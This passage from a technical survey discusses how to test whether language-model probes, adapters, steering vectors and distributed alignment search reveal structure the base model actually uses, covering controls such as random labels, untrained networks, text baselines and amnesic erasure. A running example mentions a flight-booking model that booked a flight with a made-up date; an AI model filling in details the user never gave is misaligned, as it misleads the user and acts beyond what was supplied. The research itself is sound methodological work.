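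A second code counted the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removed units that took more bits to describe than they saved. It left 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones. The results from the two codes largely agree, so a property that takes few examples to learn also tends to need only a small probe.

Still, a short code shows only that a property is easy to learn from the hidden states. In the earlier sign-agreement example, a probe that can multiply two coordinates would need only a few training examples to learn whether the signs agree, although the base model never computes this. Description length measures how much the probe still has to learn, so it can be short even when the probe itself adds the step in dispute.

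### The same probe on an untrained network

Another control runs the same probe on a network with random weights. If the score hardly falls, the base model's training cannot explain the score. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced every layer above them with random matrices. A probe on the first random layer still tagged 95.7% of words correctly, compared with 97.8% for the trained layer and 91.3% for the word vectors alone. Random layers mix in information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use. The gap between the trained and random layers was clearer in code length, which was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one. It was also clearer on a harder task, labelling phrases, where accuracy was 86.4% with the trained layer and 77.6% with the random one.

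A probe can even score higher on an untrained network than on a pretrained one. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested models pretrained on recordings of brain activity. When the task was to tell healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, a probe on the pretrained model REVE reached an AUROC of 0.570, while one on the same architecture with random weights reached 0.667. Pretraining did help with seizure detection (0.793 against 0.691).

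A large drop on the untrained network is harder to interpret than a small one. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' prefix on the real tags fell from 94% to 13%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. They conclude that the prefix learns little by itself and that GPT-2 encodes parts of speech. But accuracy on the random tags also fell, from 74% to 8%, and GPT-2 could not have encoded those. The prefix needs a trained network even to learn tags that the network doesn't already encode, so its failure on an untrained network is not evidence that GPT-2 already encoded the real ones.

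A network trained on a task where the property doesn't help may be a better baseline. Belinkov describes work in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes on these models could still learn to predict the property. Evidently, a property can become decodable as a by-product of a model learning something else.

### What the text alone gives away

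Some differences between classes are visible without any language model. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* reports that a linear probe on Qwen3-14B told three types of reasoning apart with 100% accuracy. But the 250 deductive problems all came from one benchmark, the 250 inductive problems from another, and the 250 abductive problems (inferring the best explanation) from a third. Each label therefore matched a single benchmark, and the probe could have been recognising science questions or formal-logic passages.

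The study then used regression to remove from each hidden state whatever was predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance was 33.3%.

The drop was built into the test, so it does not prove the study's conclusion that format explains the entire separation. Removing the effect of the benchmark means subtracting each benchmark's average hidden state, which leaves all three classes with the same average. The best logistic regression then gives the hidden state no weight and predicts how common each class is. This would have happened even if Qwen3-14B represented deduction, induction and abduction perfectly. The number of answer options cannot be the full explanation either, since the probe stayed almost perfect on the two benchmarks that both offer four options. It is safer to conclude that the original 100% accuracy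 is no evidence for separate reasoning modes. To find such evidence, researchers would need to compare different types of reasoning within one benchmark, with similar wording and subject matter.

As a causal check, the researchers also added the difference between two classes' average states while the model solved problems it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. The p-value was 0.286, which corresponds to five of the random directions doing at least as well. Comparing with random directions is good practice because any large push might change an answer. But the check used at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

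A more general approach is to measure how well the text alone separates the classes and ask whether the hidden states do better. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used it to look for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. A probe tries to distinguish suspect questions from questions the model probably hasn't seen. A second classifier gets everything Braun could find that distinguishes the two sets as text. This includes averaged word vectors, short character sequences, length, punctuation, and how predictable the questions are to a different model that hasn't trained on them. The excess separability at layer ℓ is

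Δ(ℓ) = A(ℓ) − A(text)

where A is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

In simulations without contamination, a test based on the probe's largest excess over a text classifier should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time when the classifier used 96 text features and 99% of the time when it used 1,200. With the same number of examples, adding features made the classifier worse at finding the real difference between the sets. Its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, and the probe's excess grew only because of this drop. A poorly trained text baseline can therefore make a model appear to have internal knowledge.

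Braun's revised test compares layers by multiplying each layer's accuracy by a weight. The weights sum to zero, so the text classifier's score cancels out. But surface differences can become easier or harder to decode in later layers even without contamination. To correct for this, the test subtracts the pattern across layers for two groups of questions that are both presumed unseen. On real models, that correction varied more between random splits than the test statistic did under the null hypothesis. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun found no contamination, even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose, so it remains open whether models represent familiarity with a text as a direction.

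### The same controls for adapters

Adapters need stricter controls than probes because they change the states that the probe reads. The two explanations for a separating adapter make these predictions:

| Control | If the adapter amplifies an existing distinction | If the adapter computes the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Train the adapter on an arbitrary rule | It needs many more examples than for the real labels | It may learn the rule about as easily |
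| Train the adapter on shuffled labels, then a new probe on the real ones | Little gain over frozen states | Little gain over frozen states |
| Attach the adapter to an untrained model | It mostly fails | It mostly fails, except on simple tasks |
| Train the adapter on a different model that reads the same text | It does worse if only the first model has the distinction | It does about as well if the models are equally capable |
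| Train a probe of equal capacity on the frozen states | It comes close to the adapter | It falls well short, unless it can compute the distinction itself |

No published study seems to have run all of these controls on a single separating adapter or steering vector, but several have run some of them.

Researchers could test how easily the Latent Critic, the adapter that flags details the user never gave, learns an arbitrary rule. Parameter names recur across conversations, so they could randomly assign a label to each parameter. For example, they might label every call that fills in a departure date "ungrounded", regardless of what the user said. They would then train the adapter on these labels and test it on new conversations with the same parameters. If it learned this rule as easily as the real one, its success on the real labels would be little evidence that the model already distinguished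 grounded from ungrounded details.

Adapters can learn arbitrary rules. Li and colleagues' prefix, which they compare to an adapter, learned 74% of the random tags, and Gröger and colleagues' adapters learned a made-up cipher. It is more useful to compare how many examples each rule takes to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adapts the coding procedure to fine-tuning for this purpose. It measures how many more bits are needed to encode the labels while the model is learning than with the fully trained model. The difference estimates how much generalisable structure training added to the weights. A small value could mean that fine-tuning only brought out an existing ability, but purely random labels also give a value near zero because they contain nothing to generalise. The measure therefore needs to be read together with performance on new examples.

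Even a large advantage for the real labels would not show that the base model already represented the distinction, because the real labels follow one rule, whether the user supplied the detail, while random labels have to be memorized for each parameter. A fairer control would use labels that also follow a single rule, but one the base model has no reason to compute, such as whether the tool's name has more letters than the user's first word. If the adapter learned that rule just as quickly, speed of learning would not be a sign that the original distinction already existed.

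**Shuffled labels.** Training an adapter on shuffled labels and then fitting a new probe to the real ones tests whether extra training would have produced the gain even without correct labels. Zare tried this with REVE, training LoRA adapters on Western brain recordings and testing them on Korean ones. But the adapters trained on correct and shuffled labels also differed in training schedule on the two-class task and in probe settings on the three-class task, so Zare doesn't treat either comparison as a measure of what the correct labels contributed.

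*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a more closely matched control in a language model. One adapter learned to associate adding a fixed direction with correct answers and subtracting it with incorrect ones, while an otherwise identical adapter trained with the signs shuffled. Adding the direction then changed the success rate by +0.008 with the first adapter and −0.011 with the second. With only 90 test questions, this difference could easily be chance. The experiment tested control over answers rather than separability, but the same design would work directly for separability.

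One control is to train the adapter on an untrained base model. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base, an earlier language model, and on a copy with random weights. At rank 2, the adapters judged whether a film review was positive with 95.0% accuracy on the trained model and 77.5% on the random one. On a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 86.1% and 52.3%. A small adapter can therefore learn a fair amount without any pretrained knowledge, especially when single words indicate the answer. Zeng and Lee also prove that, under mild conditions, adapters with a rank of half the embedding size can make one transformer compute the same function as any other of the same size. For RoBERTa-base that means rank 384, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find such an adapter.

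If the Latent Critic's adapter worked on an untrained model, its success could not come from amplifying a signal the model had learned. Failure would be much less informative, because an adapter that computes the comparison itself also needs a model that can recognise dates and names. A more informative test would use an earlier checkpoint of the same model, from before it learned to use tools. If the adapter worked equally well on that checkpoint, it could not be relying on a signal the model acquired by learning to make tool calls.

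**A different model reading the same text.** The Latent Critic's text-only judge is a partial version of this control. A full version would train an adapter on each of two models and test both on text from both models. Let S(A, B) be the score of the adapter on model A when it reads text by model B. The advantage of reading one's own text is

½[S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)]

Differences in how well the models read, or in how easy their errors are to spot, cancel out. A clearly positive result would suggest that a model's states contain information about its own text that another model can't recover. A result near zero would be less conclusive, because the gap in knowledge that caused a model's mistakes may also make it unusually bad at spotting them. It also wouldn't rule out amplification, since both models could already represent whether the text supports a detail.

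An adapter should be compared with a probe of equal capacity. It would be better to choose a probe that learns arbitrary rules about as well as the adapter does, and then compare the two on the real labels, than to match the number of trained parameters, because an adapter can also change what the frozen layers above it compute. Unlike Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's probes, the probe should also receive the frozen states at every token and from several layers. If a stronger probe performed as well as the adapter, researchers would also have to test it with random labels and on an untrained network, since it might be computing the distinction itself.

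Researchers usually train a new probe after attaching an adapter, which makes it unclear how much of the change comes from the probe. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, avoid this problem by never training their probes. They pick random directions in advance and measure how strongly a network's states along those directions correlate with the errors it will make once fully trained. For a network learning to estimate the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the average correlation rose from 0.131 to 0.192 during training. For image classification, their measures stayed close to their starting values.

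To test what an adapter changed, one could train a probe on the frozen model's states and apply it unchanged to the adapted model's states. If the probe became more accurate, the classes would have moved apart along a direction that was already informative, as amplification predicts. If accuracy improved only after retraining the probe on the adapted states, the adapter would probably have encoded the distinction along a new direction. Neither result would be conclusive, because an adapter can write a newly computed answer along an old direction or move an old signal to a new one.

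## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A distinction may pass every control on the probe and still play no part in what the base model does. Researchers test whether the base model uses the distinction by removing it or changing its value. If the model does use it, its behaviour should change in a way they can predict beforehand. Suppose some direction in the flight-booking model's hidden states records whether the user gave a date. Changing the value along that direction from "given" to "missing" should make the model more likely to ask for the date. As with patching, researchers have to run the test on the base model with no adapter attached.

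### How the argument can fail

The argument rests on two premises: removing something the model uses will change its behaviour, and removing something it doesn't use will not.

Removing a structure may leave a model's answers unchanged even if the model uses it, because the same information may be available elsewhere. Suppose a network stores the same value, +1 or −1, in two coordinates and answers "yes" when their sum is positive. Setting either coordinate to zero changes none of its answers, although the network uses both. In a transformer, the state at another token may carry the same value, or a later layer may recompute it from the rest of the text.

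The second premise fails when removal also damages something else. Longer conversations tend to contain more details, so a probe for "the user gave a date" may rely partly on the conversation's length. Erasing the probe's direction then also erases some of the model's information about length, which could account for any change in behaviour. Erasure can also produce hidden states unlike any that occurred in training, and the later layers may then malfunction for reasons unrelated to dates. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a standard that Ravfogel and colleagues set in 2021, under which researchers should change one intended factor, leave everything else as intact as they can, and compare the change in behaviour with a prediction from theory.

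Even a sound null result is evidence only that the model doesn't use the structure, which may still exist. The flight-booking model booked the flight even though the date was made up, so removing any signal that the date was made up might not change its behavior. A causal test can therefore support the claim that a structure existed before the adapter, but it is a poor way to refute that claim.

### Properties that the task does not need

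Belinkov's example of a property that can still be decoded although it never varied in training comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They then tested whether probes could distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. For one of the recurrent networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where chance was 50%. When the same network was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, the probe was right 82.9% of the time.

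Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced those vectors with random ones, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The problem is worse for large language models, because encoding almost any property of language can help them predict general text. A successful probe therefore reveals little about which of their behaviours depend on that property.

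### Removal: amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by erasing a property from BERT's final hidden states and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property. For a classifier with a single weight vector w, the erasure step replaces each hidden state h with

h − (w·h / w·w) w

which sets the component along w to zero. The classifier's score is now the same for every input. But a new classifier may find the property along another direction, so they trained one on the altered states, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear classifier beat the most common label by more than a point.

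Removing hundreds of directions would harm any model, whatever information they encoded, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. In this test, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and the unmodified model predicted about 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
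|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of structure the model uses. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part of speech back as an extra input and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that most of the drop came from losing part of speech.

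They conclude that grammatical relations also matter for word prediction, but the evidence is weak. BERT's states have only 768 coordinates, so the procedure erased nearly everything, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Restoring the correct relation brought accuracy back to only 73.8%. When they repeated the test with the words hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the property and removing random directions gave the same accuracy, 4.67%.

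Phrase boundaries are the opposite case. Probes detected them with accuracy well above the roughly 59% achieved by always guessing the more common label, yet erasing them did not hurt BERT's performance. With the words hidden, erasing them lowered performance by about one point. However, Elazar and colleagues erased the boundaries only from the final states, and they suggest that BERT may process phrase structure in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal (about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase results alone show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property at that layer.

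Later erasure methods mainly reduced the damage to other information in the hidden state. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) makes the average hidden state the same for every class, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the hidden state. In a single step, it computes the smallest average change that achieves this. It removes at most one direction fewer than there are classes, so at most 11 for the 12 coarse parts of speech, whereas amnesic probing removed 264. However, nonlinear traces of the property can survive, and erasure still damages features that correlate with it.

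### Exchange: distributed alignment search

Replacing a value with one from another input gives a more specific test than deleting it, because damage alone will rarely produce the particular output that a hypothesis predicts. It is hard to know which part of the hidden state to replace, since a variable may be spread over many coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS), described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), learns which part to replace. It starts from a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm with named variables.

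1. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source. Run the frozen network on both and save the hidden states h_b and h_s.
2. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if one of its variables took its value from the source.
3. Take k columns of a rotation matrix as a matrix P. These columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and they span the subspace that supposedly holds the variable. Replace the base's hidden state with h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), and let the rest of the network run.
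4. Calculate the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the patched network gives to the algorithm's output. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to lower the average loss over many pairs of inputs.

In the formula, Pᵀ(h_s − h_b) measures how the two states differ within the subspace, and multiplying by P turns those k numbers back into a full-length vector. The patched state therefore matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the patched network gives the same output as the algorithm.

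Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees,

h = (0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂)

and it answers "true" when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables and then combines them.

In this example, the base input is (0,1) and the source input is (1,1). The base state is (−0.34, 0.94), with a sum of 0.60, so the network outputs "false". The source state is (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88, so it outputs "true". If the algorithm takes x₁ from the source and keeps x₂ from the base, both are 1 and it outputs "true". Copying only the first coordinate of the source state into the base state gives (0.60, 0.94), with a sum of 1.54, and the network incorrectly outputs "false".

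Now let P be the single column (0.94, 0.34). The states differ by h_s − h_b = (0.94, 0.34), so Pᵀ(h_s − h_b) = 0.94² + 0.34² ≈ 1. The patched state is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true", as the hypothesis predicts. The network holds x₁ along this direction rather than in either coordinate alone.

Patching along this direction gives the correct output for all 16 base–source pairs. Copying the first coordinate gives the correct output for 15, and changing nothing does so for 12, because the swap often doesn't change the correct output. An accuracy of 75% (12 of 16) would therefore be no evidence for the hypothesis here.

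Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Aligning the network with an algorithm that first computes the two equalities gave an interchange accuracy of up to 100%, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. They also searched the subspace for "the left pair is equal" for a smaller subspace encoding the first object's identity, but accuracy was 51%, about chance. The network had evidently computed the comparison and stored its result.

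The result was different for a BERT model fine-tuned on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. A subspace at layer 9 matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with 100% accuracy. But a smaller subspace within it held the identity of the first word, with 97–98% accuracy. The larger subspace contained the two words side by side. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the model may not have compared them yet, even though the first result suggested it had.

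This is very close to the dispute over the Latent Critic. Even perfect interchange accuracy for "the user gave this date" would not show whether the base model stores the comparison or only the two things to be compared, until someone tried to split the subspace. A high score also needs separate checks, because a learned patch can work through variables or pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

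### Constraints that models encode but do not report

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, compared what probes can extract from eight frozen language models with what the models answer. The inputs were engineering sketches written as lists of lines, circles and other elements with their numerical parameters. Linear probes classified the relation between two elements as one of eight types, such as parallel, tangent or concentric. Their macro-F1, an average score over the eight classes, was 0.678 to 0.720, where chance is 0.125.

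Three controls help explain this score. Probes trained on shuffled labels did worse by 0.558 to 0.597, so fitting arbitrary labels can't explain the score. Probes on untrained copies of the models scored 0.475 to 0.546, so pretraining contributed about 0.2. Without a language model, a linear classifier on the raw numbers scored 0.372, while boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear, reached 0.697. The relation could therefore be recovered from the raw numbers, and the pretrained layers put it into a form that a linear probe could use.

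The same controls gave a different result when probes predicted whether a whole sketch has too few constraints, too many or the right number. Probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the trained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on the untrained ones, so most of the probes' performance did not depend on training the models.

Liang and colleagues then had each model name the relation by completing a line of the form "Constraint(E1,E2) =". The models scored 0.028 to 0.344, while the probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 on the same pairs. Mistral-7B chose "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preference for particular labels raised the models' range only to 0.142 to 0.380.

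Steering did not work either. In three of the models, Liang and colleagues added the difference between the average states for "no constraint" and "parallel". At the greatest strength, this moved at most 7.0% of answers to "parallel", while random directions moved up to 8.2%. For the whole-sketch property, one vector changed 99.5% of OLMo-3-7B's answers, but never to the intended label. In another test, they added noise to an element's input and then restored its clean hidden state, which often restored the probe's prediction. Because this experiment measured the probe's prediction and not the model's, it is no evidence that the model uses the relation.

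The gap shows that a relation can be linearly decodable from a model's representations even when the model fails to report it. It is weaker evidence that the model never uses the relation. The model might use it to predict the next element of a sketch, for instance, but misinterpret this unusual question and so answer it badly.

A LoRA adapter trained on 400 labelled pairs raised three models' answer scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Linear probes trained on the same pairs scored 0.611 to 0.627 on the frozen states, so much of what the adapter needed was already available in the models, although their answers alone did not show it. There is no such evidence for the Latent Critic on unfamiliar tools, where the frozen-state probe scored far below it.

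### Steering without a decodable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports the reverse combination. The steering vectors are function vectors, which make a model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the model's hidden states over prompts that each contained five solved examples, then subtracted the average for the same prompts without the examples. Adding the result to a prompt without examples should make the model name the capital.

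Nadaf used the logit lens as the decoder, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to get token predictions. Nadaf counted a task as decodable if the right answer was among the lens's ten most likely tokens for more than 10% of the unsteered prompts at some layer, and as steerable if the steered model was right more than 10% of the time. Testing 12 tasks on each of six models gave 72 cases.

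| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Steering and decoding both worked in most cases. The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-8B on capitals, where steering reached 88% with the best prompt format but the lens decoded the answer at most 5.6% of the time.

Nadaf argues that a function vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. The vectors work best when added in early layers, and applying the output layer directly to them gives mostly unrelated tokens, both of which support this view. If Nadaf is right, the dissociation is less surprising. The lens was applied to unsteered runs, in which Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time, so there may have been no correct answer to decode. The task itself is probably easy to decode, since the vector is the difference between states with and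 without the examples.

The two measurements also differ in that steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens is scored only on the next token. After steering, the lens's accuracy on capitals was still at most 7.8% at any layer. If that includes the last layer, where the lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction, the right capital must usually have come later in the output or begun with a different token from the one Nadaf checked.

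A small nonlinear probe, checked against a control with shuffled labels, found the answer in five of the ten exceptional cases. Its failure in the other five is weak evidence that the answer was absent, because the same kind of probe scored 0% on plural nouns in the two Gemma models, where the lens found the answer 80% and 90% of the time.

The study does establish that a vector can reliably change an answer without containing that answer. This is another reason not to treat a successful steering vector as proof that the base model had already computed the distinction that appears after steering.

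### Separation as a predictor of steering

Against these dissociations stands evidence that separation and steering usually go together. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built steering vectors from 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety in six models. Each vector μ was the difference between the average hidden states for desired and undesired answers. They measured separation as a signal-to-noise ratio,

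SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

where V₊ and V₋ are the variances within the two classes, summed over all coordinates. Steerability was the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer rose with the strength of the vector. The two had a correlation of 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. After adjusting for differences between datasets or between layers, the correlation was still 0.74.

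Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same pattern in a single model, Llama 2 7B. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, they reported stronger and more reliable steering on datasets whose two classes were better separated along the vector. Even so, steering moved about a third of all test examples in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

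These results are consistent with the failure of steering on the engineering sketches, because the signal-to-noise ratio counts irrelevant variation that a linear probe can ignore. In the earlier example, the averages of the two classes lie 1 apart and an irrelevant second coordinate ranges from −100 to 100. If the points are spread evenly, the ratio is about 0.00015. Dividing the second coordinate by 1,000 raises the ratio to about 9, although the classes are perfectly separable in both cases. Good probe scores on the sketches are therefore compatible with a low ratio and weak steering, though Liang and colleagues did not measure the ratio.

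Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their results are correlations and that some third factor could drive both quantities. In artificial data where they knew the true feature direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the vector μ recovered that direction. A high ratio may therefore mainly indicate that μ is a good estimate of a direction the model responds to.

Training a separating adapter pushes the adapted states apart, so a high ratio computed from those states results from the training and doesn't show that the base model would respond to the same direction. A more informative experiment would build the vector from the base model's states for supplied and invented dates, add it to the base model, and check whether the model outputs a request for the date more often than it does with random vectors of the same length.

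## Learned interventions that find variables the model does not use

Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps some of the model's activations between inputs and checks the output, so it tests more than a probe can. But like a probe, it is trained, and the training pushes the swap to produce the output that the hypothesis predicts. If the swap then produces that output, the cause may be the training rather than anything in the base model.

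### Alignment maps

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes DAS as rotating the base and source states, swapping part of them and rotating back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when a more flexible function replaces the rotation. They start from causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must affect the answer in the same way as changing the matching part of the network.

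An alignment map φ does the matching. It turns a hidden state of d numbers into d new numbers, and it must be reversible, so that φ⁻¹ recovers the original state. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own group of new coordinates, and some coordinates stay unused. To give a variable its source value, one computes

h_new = φ⁻¹(the variable's coordinates from φ(h_s), all others from φ(h_b))

and runs the remaining frozen layers on h_new. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if the two give the same answer for every such swap between real inputs. In DAS, φ is a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

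### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that with no limit on φ, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some vector makes the remaining layers give that answer.
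4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map φ that gives every real hidden state its own number in each new coordinate. Suppose the base state becomes (7, 7) and the source state becomes (12, 12). Swapping the first coordinate gives (12, 7). No real input produces this pair, so φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere. The pair identifies both inputs, which determine the algorithm's output after the swap. The proof therefore sends (12, 7) to a vector from which the remaining layers produce that output. Assumption 3 guarantees that such a vector exists, and there are uncountably many because small changes to it leave the output the same. There are only countably many swaps, so each can have its own vector and the map stays reversible.

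The map is in effect a table that lists the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs. It requires only that the remaining layers can produce each answer. As in the earlier argument about mutual information, the hidden state identifies the text, so a sufficiently powerful function can compute the answer from it.

Such a table would be useless on new inputs. The theorem doesn't show that training could find a useful map, so that has to be tested experimentally.

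### What nonlinear maps find in practice

Sutter, Minder and colleagues used reversible neural networks as their flexible maps. They began with Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, interchange accuracy for the two equalities fell substantially at the third layer, so a researcher might have concluded that the network no longer represented them there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%.

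The next experiments used Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts were sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, and the largest began to do so around training step 3,000. Yet nonlinear maps reached about 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes.

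An algorithm can fit a model that gets the answers wrong if the test only includes swaps between different inputs. In those swaps, a reversible map can supply a state that leads to the right answer. When the base and source are the same input, the map returns the original state, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. Comparing interchange accuracy with the model's ordinary accuracy therefore exposes this kind of false alignment, but only in models that fail the task.

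Flexible maps didn't always succeed. In the equality task, no map scored much above 50% for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity. The nonlinear map scored above 99% on its training data when there were 1,000 examples, but never above 55% when there were 1.28 million. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that their map was too small to fit the function the theorem describes.

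Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Let a, b and c each record whether two objects match. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained some networks to store the first formula's variables in their second layer and others to store the second formula's. With rotations, both kinds of network scored about 100% for their own formula. For the other formula, networks trained on the first scored about 75%, and those trained on the second about 65%. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm a network had been trained to use. The comparison favoured rotations, because the training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons.

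### The dilemma

A researcher who allows only linear maps has to assume that the model stores its variables linearly. If the test fails, the variable may be absent or stored nonlinearly. Allowing every reversible map removes that assumption, but then every algorithm for the task passes, so passing is not evidence for any of them. Maps of intermediate complexity generally give intermediate accuracy, and there is no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and point out that researchers never settled how complex probes should be either.

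Sutter, Minder and colleagues' Pythia results give some reason to prefer linear maps. As the model trained, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance on the task, while the eight-layer nonlinear map was near perfect throughout. They say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but they cannot justify the inference formally. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

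### How a linear map can go wrong

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that linear maps can also find variables the model does not use. The example adds one neuron to a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

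We can write the hidden state as (gender, number). The gender coordinate is the new neuron. The number coordinate is a direction the model already uses, and it makes the verb plural when positive and singular when negative. Suppose the base, "The man next to the counter", has the state (−1, −0.5), and the source, "The woman next to the counter", has (+1, −0.5). The model continues both with "is". The hypothesis to test is the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

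Now swap the component along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2:

h_s − h_b = (2, 0)

u·(h_s − h_b) = √2

h_b + √2 u = (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, +0.5)

The number coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are", as the absurd rule predicts. The reverse swap, from the man's sentence into the woman's, gives (1, −0.5) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1.5), so the model writes "is", which also fits the rule.

Swapping either coordinate alone would leave the verb unchanged, because the gender neuron has no effect on the output and the number coordinate is the same in both sentences. Swapping along the diagonal changes the verb because it turns a difference in gender into a shift in number. The map joins a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

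A rotation can do this only to a limited extent. If u makes an angle θ with the gender axis, the swap shifts the number coordinate by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ, which is at most 1. Had the number coordinate started at −1.5, no rotation could have made the verb plural. Any invertible linear map turns the one-coordinate swap into

h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)] w

where r is the direction along which the swap measures the difference and w the direction along which it adds the result. A rotation makes r and w the same. An invertible linear map requires only that r·w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the swap takes (−1, −1.5) to (1, 0.5), and the verb flips.

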